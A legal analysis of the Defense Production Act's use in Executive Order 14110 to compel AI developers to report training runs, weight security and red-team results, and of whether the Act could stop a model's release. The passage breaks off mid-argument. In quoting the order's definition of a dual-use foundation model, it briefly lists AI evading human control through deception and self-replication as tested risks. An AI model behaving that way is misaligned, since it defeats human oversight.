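# The Defense Production Act in Executive Order 14110 and its limits for restricting AI model releases

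## What did the 2023 order require, and what is the Defense Production Act?

Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), was President Joe Biden's main directive on artificial intelligence, signed on 30 October 2023. Most of it gave tasks to federal agencies, on matters from testing standards to visas for foreign researchers. Section 4.2 also applied to private companies. It told the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report what they were training, how they guarded it and how their models had done in safety tests. A president can instruct agencies on his own authority, but he generally needs an act of Congress to impose duties on a company. For these duties Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (the Act), a Korean War statute on industrial mobilisation. President Trump revoked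 the order on 20 January 2025. The legal argument still matters because a later president who wanted reports from AI companies, or wanted to block the release of a dangerous model, might well turn to the same statute.

### The Act and its three titles

According to *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, a Congressional Research Service report by Neenan and Nicastro (2023), the Truman administration wanted to restore controls on industry after war broke out in Korea in June 1950, because those from the Second World War had mostly lapsed. The Act became law on 8 September. Its seven titles let the president ration consumer goods, requisition property, cap wages and prices, and force the settlement of some labour disputes, among other things. Congress let four of the titles lapse in 1953. Most of the Act's powers expire unless renewed, and Congress had renewed the other three titles 53 times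 by 2023.

Title I of Congress's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950) gives the president two powers. Under the priorities authority, he can make a company accept certain orders and fill them before its other work. Under the allocations authority, he can direct the distribution of materials, services and facilities. Title III lets him use loans, loan guarantees and purchases to help industry expand the supply of critical goods. Title VII contains definitions and various other powers. Presidents have used the Act outside wartime. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the first Trump administration and the Biden administration both invoked it against COVID-19, and President Trump invoked Title III in April 2026 to increase the supply of natural gas.

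The order's reporting duties depend on section 705, in Title VII, which lets the president obtain information and require reports from any person, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as he judges necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act. This power expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. A competent official must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer, or wilfully discloses a company's confidential answers, faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

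Nearly every power in the Act is tied to the term "national defense", which covers much more than the armed forces. The Act's definition includes military and energy production, military and infrastructure aid to foreign countries, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity". It also includes civil emergency preparedness and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. The Act defines critical infrastructure as systems "whether physical or cyber-based" whose loss would cripple national security, which includes the economy and public health or safety. Congress broadened the definition gradually, as Neenan and Nicastro note, so powers first meant for military supply are now also used to respond to natural disasters and terrorist attacks. A House bill that the Congressional Research Service described in August 2026 would widen the definition again,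 with an emphasis on public health events.

The Act gives its powers to the president, who delegates most of them through a standing order, Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in March 2012. The law firm Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026) calls it the government's operating manual for the Act. The order, published by the White House as *National Defense Resources Preparedness* (2012), divides the Title I powers by type of resource. The Agriculture Department handles food, the Energy Department handles energy, and Health and Human Services handles health resources, among others. Commerce handles whatever is left, which presumably includes AI models and computing services. Commerce also analyses whether particular industries can support the national defense, and it can use section 705 to collect the information it needs. It has delegated that work to its Bureau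 of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs US export controls. BIS normally does the work through industrial base assessments, mandatory surveys of one defense-relevant industry at a time. A 2026 amendment, the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act*, gave the Energy Secretary a share in Commerce's powers over domestic energy supplies.

### What companies had to report

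Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose its requirements. Most applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". Under the order's definition, such a model is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting pieces of the data, without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and is useful across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health and safety. The order's examples are helping non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Safeguards do not exempt a model from the definition. The wording about security, the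 economy and public health and safety closely follows the Act's definition of critical infrastructure, probably because the drafters wanted the reporting requirements to fall within the Act's authority.

Such a company had to report, on an ongoing basis, on three subjects.

- **Training.** It had to describe its current and planned training and development work, including the physical and digital security that kept the training process safe from sophisticated attackers.
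- **Model weights.** These are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run it. The company had to report who owned them, who possessed them, and what it did to protect them.
- **Safety tests.** It had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm or to find its flaws, and describe what it had done to meet safety objectives.

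The second duty required companies to describe how they protected model weights. People often call it a rule on protecting weights, but the order set no security standard for them, and section 4.2 did not require a company with weak security to improve it. Section 4.1 asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance on secure software development for these models, but only as best practice for industry to adopt.

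The duty to report test results had a similar gap. NIST was to write guidance on red-teaming, and companies would then report the results of tests based on it. Until then, they had to report the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. This interim clause covered only tests "that the company has conducted", so a developer that had never tested for biological risk had no result to report, and the clause did not require it to run the test.

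The order also required companies, individuals and other organisations to report any large-scale computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed, including its location and total computing power. This applied even if they trained no models.

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the order used computing power as a stand-in for danger, because nobody can say in advance whether an unfinished model will be dangerous in the ways the definition lists. The interim threshold for a general model was more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps) in training. For a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, it was 10^23, a thousand times lower. A computing cluster was covered if its machines sat in one data centre, were linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that full speed, a cluster would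 take about twelve days to reach 10^26 operations. The White House text applied the duties to "any model" above the threshold, so a company had to report even if no one had yet shown its model to be capable of harm.

### Foreign cloud customers and open weights

Sections 4.2(c) and (d) of the order, which are easy to confuse with these duties, dealt with foreigners who rent American computing power. Commerce was to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign customer that trained a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity, and to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities. These provisions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the president regulate foreign transactions in a declared emergency, and not on the Defense Production Act. Biden told the Speaker of the House this in the letter that accompanied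 the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The difference matters for the question of bans because these provisions contain the only prohibition in section 4.2, which concerned access to computers and not the release of models. Cloud providers would have to bar a foreign reseller from selling their services unless the reseller reported such training runs.

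The order addressed the publication of models in two places, and in both it sought advice. Section 4.6 covered open-weight release, the publishing of a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. It cited "substantial benefits to innovation" and also security risks, such as users removing a model's safeguards, and directed Commerce to consult the public and send the president a report with policy recommendations within 270 days. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce agency with that task, published the report in July 2024. The agency found too little evidence to determine whether restrictions on open weights were warranted, and it did not recommend any at that point. It proposed that the government collect evidence, monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew. Section 4.4 directed the Department of Homeland Security to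 make recommendations on regulating the "training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might help to make weapons of mass destruction.

### How Commerce carried out the order

BIS sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Three days later, the White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024) announced that Commerce had used the Act to compel reports on the most powerful systems and on large clusters. The rule for cloud providers was still a draft. In *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, Boak (2024) quoted Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, as saying that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies had to meet that bar. Section 4.2 required companies to disclose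 information but did not require them to meet such a bar, and Boak noted that they did not yet have a common standard to test against.

The survey was a single round of questions. On 11 September 2024, BIS proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) to make the reporting regular. It would have covered US citizens and permanent residents, entities organised under US law (including their foreign branches) and any individual in the country. Each quarter, they would have had to tell BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, that they were working on or planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent them detailed questions to answer within 30 days. The questions had to cover the order's three subjects, as well as other information on a model's safety and reliability, or on activities or risks of concern to national security. After a report, a company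 with nothing new to declare would have had to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

The proposal also raised the network speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second, dropped the condition that the machines sit in one data centre, and moved biological models to a separate survey. BIS expected the rule to apply to between zero and 15 companies, all well-resourced technology firms. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, which for 15 companies is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The Federal Register notice cites section 705 as the authority for the collection and describes the collection as an ongoing assessment of the AI industry. The main dispute was whether section 705 authorizes such a collection. BIS had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order.

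### A worked example

Suppose the proposed rule had taken effect, and an American company now plans to train a general model with 2 × 10^26 operations and then publish the weights. It is building a cluster for this with a theoretical speed of 2 × 10^20 operations per second. Real training runs fall well short of theoretical speed, and at a third of it, this one takes about 35 days, from 1 August to early September.

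| Date | What the company does | What it owes the government |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | Plans the run and builds the cluster | Notice of both, since both fall within the next six months |
| By late May | Prepares for training | Answers to BIS's first questions: training plans, security of the training process, details of the cluster |
| 15 July | Makes final preparations | A second quarterly notice |
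| August to mid-October | Trains the model, then red-teams it | Nothing until the next notice |
| 15 October | Finishes its tests | Notice of the past quarter's run |
| 25 October | Posts the weights online | No application, no waiting period, no approval |
| Mid-November | Supports users of the model | Answers to BIS's new questions: who owns and holds the weights, how it protected them, what the tests found |

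On this timetable, the government learns the test results about three weeks after the public gets the model. A more cautious company might send the results sooner, and BIS could ask it follow-up questions over the summer, but the rule gave BIS no way to make the company delay the release. In November, the company would have to report that anyone might have the weights, and its account of how it protected them would end at 25 October.

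If the tests showed that the model gave a novice real help with a biological weapon, the company would have to report that result, and it would risk the fine and prison term in section 705 if it wilfully withheld it. But the company could report the result in full, leave the weights online, and still meet every duty that section 4.2 imposed on it.

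## Did the Act authorise the reporting duty?

Section 705 is probably broad enough to support a demand for information that AI companies already had. The government would still have had to connect that demand to its work under the Act, and critics reasonably argued that it had not. No court decided the point. The Act gives much weaker support for ordering new safety tests or making a company hand over its model, two demands that people on both sides have often confused with reporting.

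### The text of section 705

The order cited the Act as a whole and named no specific provision. In *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock and co-authors inferred that the order relied on section 705. The order's language about information, reports and records resembles that section, and later Commerce Department statements also suggested the connection. BIS confirmed this in September 2024 by citing section 705 in its proposed rule.

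Under the usual test, an executive order binds private companies only if the Constitution or Congress gives the president the power to do so. *The AI Executive Order* (2023), a client alert that the law firm Morrison Foerster published a week after the signing, applied this test and left open whether the Act gave that power.

The Act allows the president to obtain information from any person, require reports and record-keeping, take sworn testimony, and inspect "books, records, and other writings, premises or property". He may use these powers as far as is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or the administration" of the Act and the rules and orders under it. They last until two years after the Act ends.

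The phrase "in his discretion" favours the government because it lets the president judge what he needs to know. The reference to enforcing or administering the Act limits this power, so he cannot demand information merely because he finds it useful. Most of the serious legal argument concerns this limit.

If a company asks for confidential treatment, the section also bars the government from publishing its answers unless the president determines that secrecy would harm the national defense. A company that ignores a subpoena faces a court order and then punishment for contempt, in addition to the fine and prison term for wilful refusal. The $10,000 fine is trivial for a large AI developer, so the threat of contempt or prison probably matters more. At a House hearing in March 2024, Representative William Timmons asked whether the chief executive or the board would go to jail, and no witness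 could answer. The Act defines "person" to include individuals and corporations, so a prosecutor could presumably charge the company, an executive who deliberately withheld a report, or both.

### How the government had used it

The Institute for Law & AI's recent example of an industrial base assessment is a study of supply chains in information and communications technology, which BIS finished in February 2022. BIS had assessed the American AI sector once before, in 1994.

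BIS had used the Act to collect information from companies for decades, which contradicts some of the testimony in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), the published record of the March 2024 hearing. Representative Tim Burchett asked whether anyone had used the Act to extract information from companies rather than to encourage production. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, replied, "Not that I am aware of." Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which promotes emerging technologies, had heard of a Commerce request under Biden's order but knew of no earlier one.

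A remark by the first President Bush gives critics better support. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, he objected that using section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses. Bullock and co-authors accept that the remark has no legal force but take it as a sign that the order's use of the section was unusual. It is weak evidence of that, because Bush was objecting to the ordinary surveys that BIS went on to conduct, including the 1994 AI survey.

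### The objections to the legal basis

By January 2024, technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were all attacking the use of the Act, according to *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024), a news report reposted by AllSides. The administration replied that AI's threat to national security justified using the Act.

Twenty state attorneys general, led by Sean Reyes of Utah, argued in a February 2024 letter to the Commerce Secretary that the Act is about production, not restriction. According to a press release from the Utah Attorney General, they said that the president may order the production of materials for military defense but may not supervise the development of a new technology. Representative Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the March hearing, cited the letter and called the order's use of the Act "quite frankly, illegal". Thierer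 said that the order "flips the Defense Production Act on its head".

Bullock and co-authors call this objection legally dubious, and the Act's text supports them on reporting. Its definition of national defense goes well beyond military supply, and its opening statement of policy says that the government should use its powers to reduce the country's vulnerability to terrorist attacks. In any case, Section 705 is a power to ask questions, and a company that answers them neither produces anything for the government nor withholds anything from the market. The objection would be much stronger against an attempt to block a release.

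Chilson argued more narrowly to the committee that the Act deals with threats to industry's ability to supply what the country needs for defense and disaster recovery, and that AI faced no such threat. If anything, he said, the White House seemed worried about an oversupply. But section 705 does not require the government to find a shortage before it asks questions. The Act's policy statement tells defense agencies to "continuously assess" whether industry can meet production needs, and they could hardly detect a coming shortage if they could survey only industries that already had one.

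The weakest of the legal objections is that the Act could not be used without an emergency. Mace told the hearing that the Act gives the president extraordinary powers for war or national emergency. The country was not at war, she said, and if AI was an emergency it was not a temporary one. But Section 705 does not mention an emergency, and the Act's policy statement calls for assessments "under both peacetime and emergency conditions". Congress wrote it into the Act where it wanted an emergency to make a difference. For example, the president must normally make a series of findings before the government guarantees a loan under Title III, but the Act waives this requirement during a declared national emergency.

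Mace also complained that the new powers had no logical end date. Bullock and co-authors reject the first two objections but take this one more seriously. Past surveys covered an industry at one moment, whereas the order required reports "on an ongoing basis". They conclude that such an aggressive peacetime use of section 705 raises potentially troubling questions of executive overreach.

The Act's text does not rule out a reporting duty with no end date. It allows the president to "require such reports and the keeping of such records" as he needs, which naturally covers repeated reports, and a duty to assess industry continuously is hard to perform with a single questionnaire. However, BIS must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it begins, and the longer a collection runs and the more subjects it covers, the harder it is to show that BIS did so. A court would probably have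 examined the rule closely because it had no end date, but not struck it down for that reason alone.

**The information served no programme under the Act.** Ashley Mehra, then a law student at Yale, developed this objection most fully for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. In *Executive Orders on AI*, Mehra (2025) reads section 705's broad language as giving the president wide discretion, but only to enforce or administer the Act. She argues that the Act exists to keep critical goods and services available for national defense, while the order collected information mainly to help the government design future regulation. AI was not in short supply, and she puts the AI market's revenue in the year after the order at more than $214 billion. Chilson had made a similar point at the hearing, saying that section 4.2 monitored an industry for risks unrelated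 to production.

Mehra draws her legal test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court reviewed an order that President Clinton issued under a law on government purchasing. That law also gave the president wide discretion, but the court required a clear "nexus", or connection, between his order and the law's purposes. Under this test, it would not have been enough for Biden to say that the reports might make the country safer.

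Her account of the order's purposes is less convincing. The passages she quotes on fraud, bias and the displacement of workers come from the order's general statements of purpose and principle, not from section 4.2. That section's stated aim was "to ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". The drafters evidently chose "availability" to tie the duty to the Act's concern with supply.

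Section 705 lets the government collect information for administering the Act, so whether it covers the reporting duty depends on what BIS was asking. The armed forces and power grid operators may come to depend on American AI models, so it matters to them who owns the weights, whether a foreign government could steal them, and where the large computing clusters are. Those are facts about an industry's capacity to support national defense, much like the facts BIS gathers about other suppliers. A test result showing that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon is different, because it describes a danger that the industry's product creates. The government could reply that national defense includes homeland security, which includes preventing terrorist attacks. It would still have to identify something it was doing under the Act that called for the result, because a general interest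 in national defense does not satisfy section 705.

This objection therefore stands against at least some of the questions, though the government would probably have won on most of them because of the words "in his discretion". Even Mehra expects that courts would defer to an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities in order to guard against foreign adversaries. She would also let the president require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on defense networks. She objects less to compulsory disclosure than to Biden's reasons for it and the breadth of what he asked for.

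Congress has amended the Defense Production Act many times since the 1950s, and the current text lets the president designate "any technology" as critical if he considers it essential to the national defense. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing Should Prompt Congressional Reevaluation* calls it "almost certain" that the Congress of the 1950s did not intend to give presidents control or licensing power over technologies like AI. That is surely right, but it concerns the Act before those amendments. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026) criticises the "ever-expanding definition of national defense" more generally, but Congress itself expanded that definition.

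The taxpayers' group also saw little provable link between AI and national defense. It pointed to a $5 million prize, then unclaimed, for a model that could match a gold medallist at the Mathematical Olympiad, and said that even this ability was far from being able to design weapons of mass destruction. That argument rested on what models could do at the time, so it weakens as they improve.

Chilson told the committee that Congress was considering 28 bills on AI and that the Act did not let a president "skip ahead". Representative Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, answered that none of the 28 had become law and that a failure to legislate almost demands that another branch act. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution also defended the use of the Act as a response to congressional inaction. Their argument fails the legal test that Morrison Foerster set out, because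 congressional inaction does not give a president power over companies. However, pending bills do not take away a power that an existing statute gives him. It remains unclear whether a court would apply the major questions doctrine and require clearer words from Congress before allowing such an important use of an old law. That question is more pressing for a ban than for a questionnaire.

### Objections to the policy

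Many of the complaints at the hearing would have applied even if Congress itself had passed the reporting duty. Mace doubted that Commerce could keep the companies' secrets, since hackers had broken into the Commerce Secretary's email account the year before. She also cited a warning by John Villasenor of Brookings that the reports could give foreign spies a list of targets. This worry is reasonable, and section 705 does little to address it, because its confidentiality rule only restricts what officials may disclose.

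Chilson predicted, as Morrison Foerster had, that some developers would keep their models small enough to avoid reporting. The attorneys general wrote, in a passage that Fox News quoted, that the order could lead to federal control of AI for "political ends", such as censoring a model's answers in the name of fighting disinformation. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a conservative advocacy group, objected to the Act as a whole. In *Preventing Abuse of the Defense Production Act*, a letter to a House subcommittee, Schmidt and Kimbrell (2024) argued that the Act lacks checks and balances and invites abuse. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, which they said hindered innovation.

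Turner Lee disagreed with most of this at the hearing. She expected clear federal requirements to help companies innovate by giving them more certainty. Neither side's predictions affect whether section 705 covered the reports.

### Reports, tests and the model itself

Some critics attacked duties that the order did not impose. Reyes objected to "mandatory testing and reporting requirements". Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the committee that companies would have to submit to "government-run red teaming". The order's interim rule required companies to report only the results of tests they had already run, and it did not put officials in charge of any tests. The distinction matters in law. When the Defense Secretary threatened in February 2026 to use the Act against the AI company Anthropic, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *What the Defense Production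 Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that what the Act allows depends on what the government is actually demanding.

A demand for existing test results fits easily within section 705, provided that BIS can show the link to the Act. An order to run new tests is harder to justify. The section lets the president obtain information, require reports and inspect records, which implies that the information already exists. A government lawyer could reply that surveys often make companies calculate new figures. But adding up a factory's capacity takes far less work than having experts spend weeks trying to get biological weapons advice out of a model, and no clause in section 705 mentions experiments. The order was ambiguous about whether companies had to run new tests. It told them to report results from testing based on NIST's guidance once that guidance had been issued. If BIS had read this as a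 duty to carry out the tests, its legal case would have been much weaker.

Requiring a company to hand over a model would go further still. In May 2026, when the Trump administration was considering a system that would give the government first access to new models, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that no power in the Act clearly allows compulsory vetting. Title I concerns contracts and Title III concerns financial incentives. They describe Title VII as a "potpourri" of provisions that help the government run the Act, and say its information power normally means taking testimony and inspecting books, records and property to find weak points in supply chains. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives Title VII a larger role, describing it as a set of tools to "Build and Secure the National Security Innovation Base". But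 that description covers the whole title and does not show that the information power in section 705 extends to models.

Ball and Frazier are probably right that the Act does not authorise compulsory access to a model. The best textual argument against them is that section 705 lets officials inspect a company's "property", which perhaps includes the weights on its servers. But inspecting a thing is different from taking a copy away and testing it for weeks. Section 705 also lets a company avoid bringing its original records to the government by supplying a certified copy or agreeing with the government on what the records contain. That rule suggests that Congress was interested in the facts in a company's files and was not thinking about officials operating its products.

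Their argument does much less to undermine the 2023 reporting duty. They accept that Commerce may use Title VII to gather information and assess industries. They also write that Biden used the Act to require "AI model testing", which overstates what the order did. They recommend voluntary testing before release, which would not need the Act.

### Why no court decided

Opponents raised the possibility of a lawsuit from the start, but nobody appears to have filed one against the reporting duty. Bullock and co-authors knew of none in July 2024, and in January 2025 Mehra was still writing about what courts might do. Trump revoked the order that month, before BIS had finished its rule. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the advocacy group Protect Democracy explains that its September 2026 case seeks information about a later framework for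 reviewing advanced models. That case does not challenge the reporting duty.

The companies with the best claim to sue had little reason to do so. Several of the largest had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would work on safety and report publicly on what their systems could do, so a suit over confidential reports would have been awkward. Complying was also legally safe, because Section 707 shields anyone who obeys a rule or order under the Act from liability for doing so, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. The think tanks and state officials who objected most loudly had no reports to file because they did not train such models, and a court might well have found that they lacked standing to sue.

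## Could the Act be used to stop a model from being released?

The Act probably could not be used to stop a model from being released, although an order under it might delay a release while a court considered the order. The Act does not authorize the government to forbid a company from publishing something it has made. The allocations authority comes closest because its wording is broad, but the same section sets a limit that a release ban could hardly satisfy. The government would also face challenges under the major questions doctrine and the First Amendment.

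Suppose an American company has trained a model and plans to post its weights in ten days. The company's tests show that the model gives a novice real help with a biological weapon. The company has reported this to the government but still intends to publish the weights. The president wants to stop the release and has only the Defense Production Act to rely on.

### Demands for information and priority orders

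Under section 705, the president could subpoena the full test results and question the company's executives under oath before the ten days were up. He could perhaps also require every developer to file a report a month before publishing weights. But if a company posted its weights without filing, its offence would be failing to file the report, not publishing the weights.

Section 706 lets the president ask a federal court to stop anyone who "is about to engage in" conduct that would violate the Act. He could use it to block a model's release only if some other provision made publishing the weights unlawful.

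The priorities authority lets the President require that work under contracts he chooses "shall take priority over performance under any other contract or order". James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, wrote in his 2021 paper for CSET that the Defense Department uses this authority about 300,000 times a year. Most of these orders carry a "DO" rating, which puts them ahead of ordinary commercial work. A "DX" rating, for the most urgent needs, puts an order ahead of both DO-rated orders and ordinary work.

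The Defense Department could try to delay a release by placing a DX order for a month of the company's engineers and computers, but this might not work, because posting a file takes few people and little time. A company that gives its weights away may also have no competing contract for the order to displace. In addition, the president must consider the contract necessary or appropriate for the national defense, and one whose only purpose was to keep engineers busy would be hard to defend.

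The same clause lets the president "require acceptance and performance" of such contracts by anyone he finds capable of the work. A lawyer might draft a contract giving the Defense Department an exclusive licence to the model, and he could then order the company to accept it. This would work better than the DX order, because the promise of exclusivity would itself rule out publication.

It is still doubtful that the Act's priority clause could be used to stop a release. Baker finds the text unclear even on whether a company must accept new contracts or only fill its existing ones in a certain order, although federal disaster agencies seem to think it must accept new ones. Rozenshtein points out that Commerce's rules let a company reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", unless Commerce directs otherwise. A company that publishes its models does not normally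 sell a promise to keep them secret. The clause also lets the government go ahead of other customers, whereas an exclusive licence would shut them out altogether.

### The allocations authority

The best argument for a ban rests on the president's power to allocate "materials, services, and facilities". He may do this "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he considers necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. His order might allocate a model's weights to the Defense Department, the national laboratories and any other user that Commerce approves, and none to the public.

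Baker calls the wording "broad, if not breathtaking", and it gives a government lawyer a lot of room to argue. Allocation has always involved denying things to people. In the Korean War, the government rationed aluminium and copper between military and civilian production, so a civilian manufacturer could get less because the armed forces needed more. The Act's definition of materials includes "products" and "items of supply", which could perhaps cover a file of weights. Stopping a release would also fit the Act's purpose, since national defense includes preventing terrorist attacks. Bullock and co-authors cite guidance from the committee that coordinates the Title I powers, under which agencies can use those powers to protect against terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics.

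The word "allocate" makes it difficult to use the Act to stop a release, because it implies dividing up a limited supply. Copper that goes into shells cannot also go into pipes, so somebody has to decide who gets it. But as Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal risks of restricting dangerous AI, advanced chips may be scarce, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy them at will. The Defense Department could take a copy without leaving fewer for everyone else, so an order that gave the public none would not be dividing up a limited supply. Allocation makes more sense for access to a model that runs on a company's own servers, because computing power is limited, but here the president would be trying to stop people from downloading the weights.

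The government has also hardly used the power. Baker found no apparent use since the Korean War, apart from designating civilian aircraft for possible military service. Bullock and co-authors say no administration has used it since the end of the Cold War. Rozenshtein writes that the Trump and Biden administrations both used the Act's broader compulsion powers to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, but Bullock and co-authors say Biden never invoked allocations. Even on Rozenshtein's account, the aim was to get scarce goods to the people who needed them.

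Baker expects opponents to argue that the power has lapsed through disuse. American courts rarely accept that argument, so the long disuse would probably matter more as evidence that Congress never meant the power to be so broad.

### What section 101(b) requires

Section 101(b) limits both the priorities and allocations authorities. The president may not use them to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" unless he makes two findings. The first is that the material is "scarce and critical" and essential to the national defense. The second is that meeting defense needs without such control would disrupt the civilian market badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship".

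Baker describes these findings as a limit on allocations, but the enacted text applies them to all "the powers granted in this section", which include priorities. The text does not require findings for every allocation, however. An order sending one chipmaker's next shipment to the Air Force would presumably need none, because it would not control the market as a whole. A ban on publishing a model's weights would almost certainly need them, because its purpose is to keep the model from the public.

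The president could not easily make either finding. A file the company is about to give away to everyone is not scarce, and the armed forces could download it on the day of release. Section 101(b) deals with things the country needs and cannot get enough of, whereas the president wants to ban this model because it is dangerous. Courts tend to defer to presidents on questions of defense, but a finding that this file was scarce would contradict undisputed facts.

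The government probably couldn't avoid the findings required by section 101(b) by calling the release a service, even though that section mentions only materials. The Act's definition of services includes efforts needed for the "distribution" of a "critical technology item", but the Act defines such an item as a kind of material. A court would therefore probably see an order against distributing the item as control over the material itself.

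### Indirect control through chips and work orders

Bullock and co-authors describe two less direct ways to use Title I. The government could allocate scarce chips only to companies that meet licence conditions set by BIS. Or it could order companies that do not meet those conditions to put other work ahead of developing dangerous models.

Controlling chips avoids the problem of copying, because a chip can be in only one data centre at a time. The government could even try to require companies to get approval before publishing weights as a condition of receiving chips. Section 101(b) would probably still apply, but the president could much more plausibly call chips scarce and critical. The president would also have to show that defense users could not get enough chips without disrupting the civilian market.

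Both routes act on hardware and training, well before publication. In this case the company already has its chips and has finished training, so the government could only threaten its next model. Bullock and co-authors call the approach "unprecedentedly aggressive" and unlikely, and note that during the pandemic the government used priorities to increase production, not to prevent it. Mark and Scher concede that a generous reading of the Act might let the government make cloud providers favour customers it has vetted or refuse those it hasn't. But they add that the provision is meant to secure resources for national security, not to restrict access to them.

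### Voluntary agreements

The president could instead ask the company to agree with its competitors that none of them will publish models with such test results. Competitors who jointly withhold a product ordinarily risk an antitrust suit, but section 708 gives a company a defence against civil and criminal antitrust actions if it acts within an approved agreement. The president may consult companies about these "voluntary agreements and plans of action" if he finds conditions that may directly threaten the national defense. Bullock and co-authors suggest that AI companies could use such agreements to adopt shared safety standards or to pause increases in the size of training runs. They call the possible result a "voluntary pseudo-licensing regime".

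But the procedure is slow. The Attorney General and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, or their delegates, must attend the meetings that develop an agreement, and the government must announce each meeting at least seven days ahead. The Attorney General must then find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Once the agreement is in force, the government must actively supervise it, and it expires after five years unless officials renew it. A company that relies on the defence in court must prove that its conduct fell within the agreement.

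Section 708 is the firmest legal basis in the Act for holding models back. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used its procedure in August 2020 for an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies. But officials could hardly complete the procedure in ten days, and a company determined to publish its model could refuse to join the agreement.

### The major questions doctrine

The major questions doctrine requires the executive to have clear authorisation from Congress for powers of vast economic or political significance. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (20 February 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not allow President Trump to impose tariffs, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, wrote that the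 doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes and that it applied even though tariffs affect foreign affairs. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough to decide the case. Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito would have upheld the tariffs.

Ronald Levin, a law professor at Washington University, concluded in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that the major questions doctrine may matter less than it once seemed to. Justice Barrett now describes the version she supports as ordinary statutory interpretation, and Levin sees no sign that Chief Justice Roberts would have decided the tariff case differently without the doctrine.

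A release ban would have several features that troubled Roberts, including that the statute's wording is general and no earlier president had used it this way. Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that a government approval system for AI models would raise a major question. The government would have some good replies. As Rozenshtein notes, the Act is openly a law for directing the economy, so Congress clearly authorised some compulsion. Roberts also stressed that only Congress has the power to impose tariffs in peacetime, which makes tariffs a special case. And an order against one dangerous model is a smaller claim of power than a licensing system for the whole industry.

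Even if the government won that argument, it would still have to show that "allocate" can mean "forbid". Congress has used explicit language for prohibitions in other provisions. The emergency powers law in the tariff case lets the president "prevent or prohibit" certain foreign transactions. The Defense Production Act itself forbids people to hoard materials that the president has designated as scarce, and section 721 lets him block foreign takeovers of American companies, which presidents had done six times between 1990 and 2021, by Baker's count. But publishing weights is neither a takeover nor hoarding, and Title I contains no similar words about publication. A ban would therefore probably fail even before justices who reject the major questions doctrine.

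### The First Amendment

Mark and Scher doubt that weights are protected speech. Engineers read and discuss the algorithms that train a model, but nobody reads its trillions of parameters for ideas. Weights instruct a machine, much like object code, the machine-readable form of a program. As Mark and Scher read a 1999 case about encryption software, a federal appeals court declined to treat object code as speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

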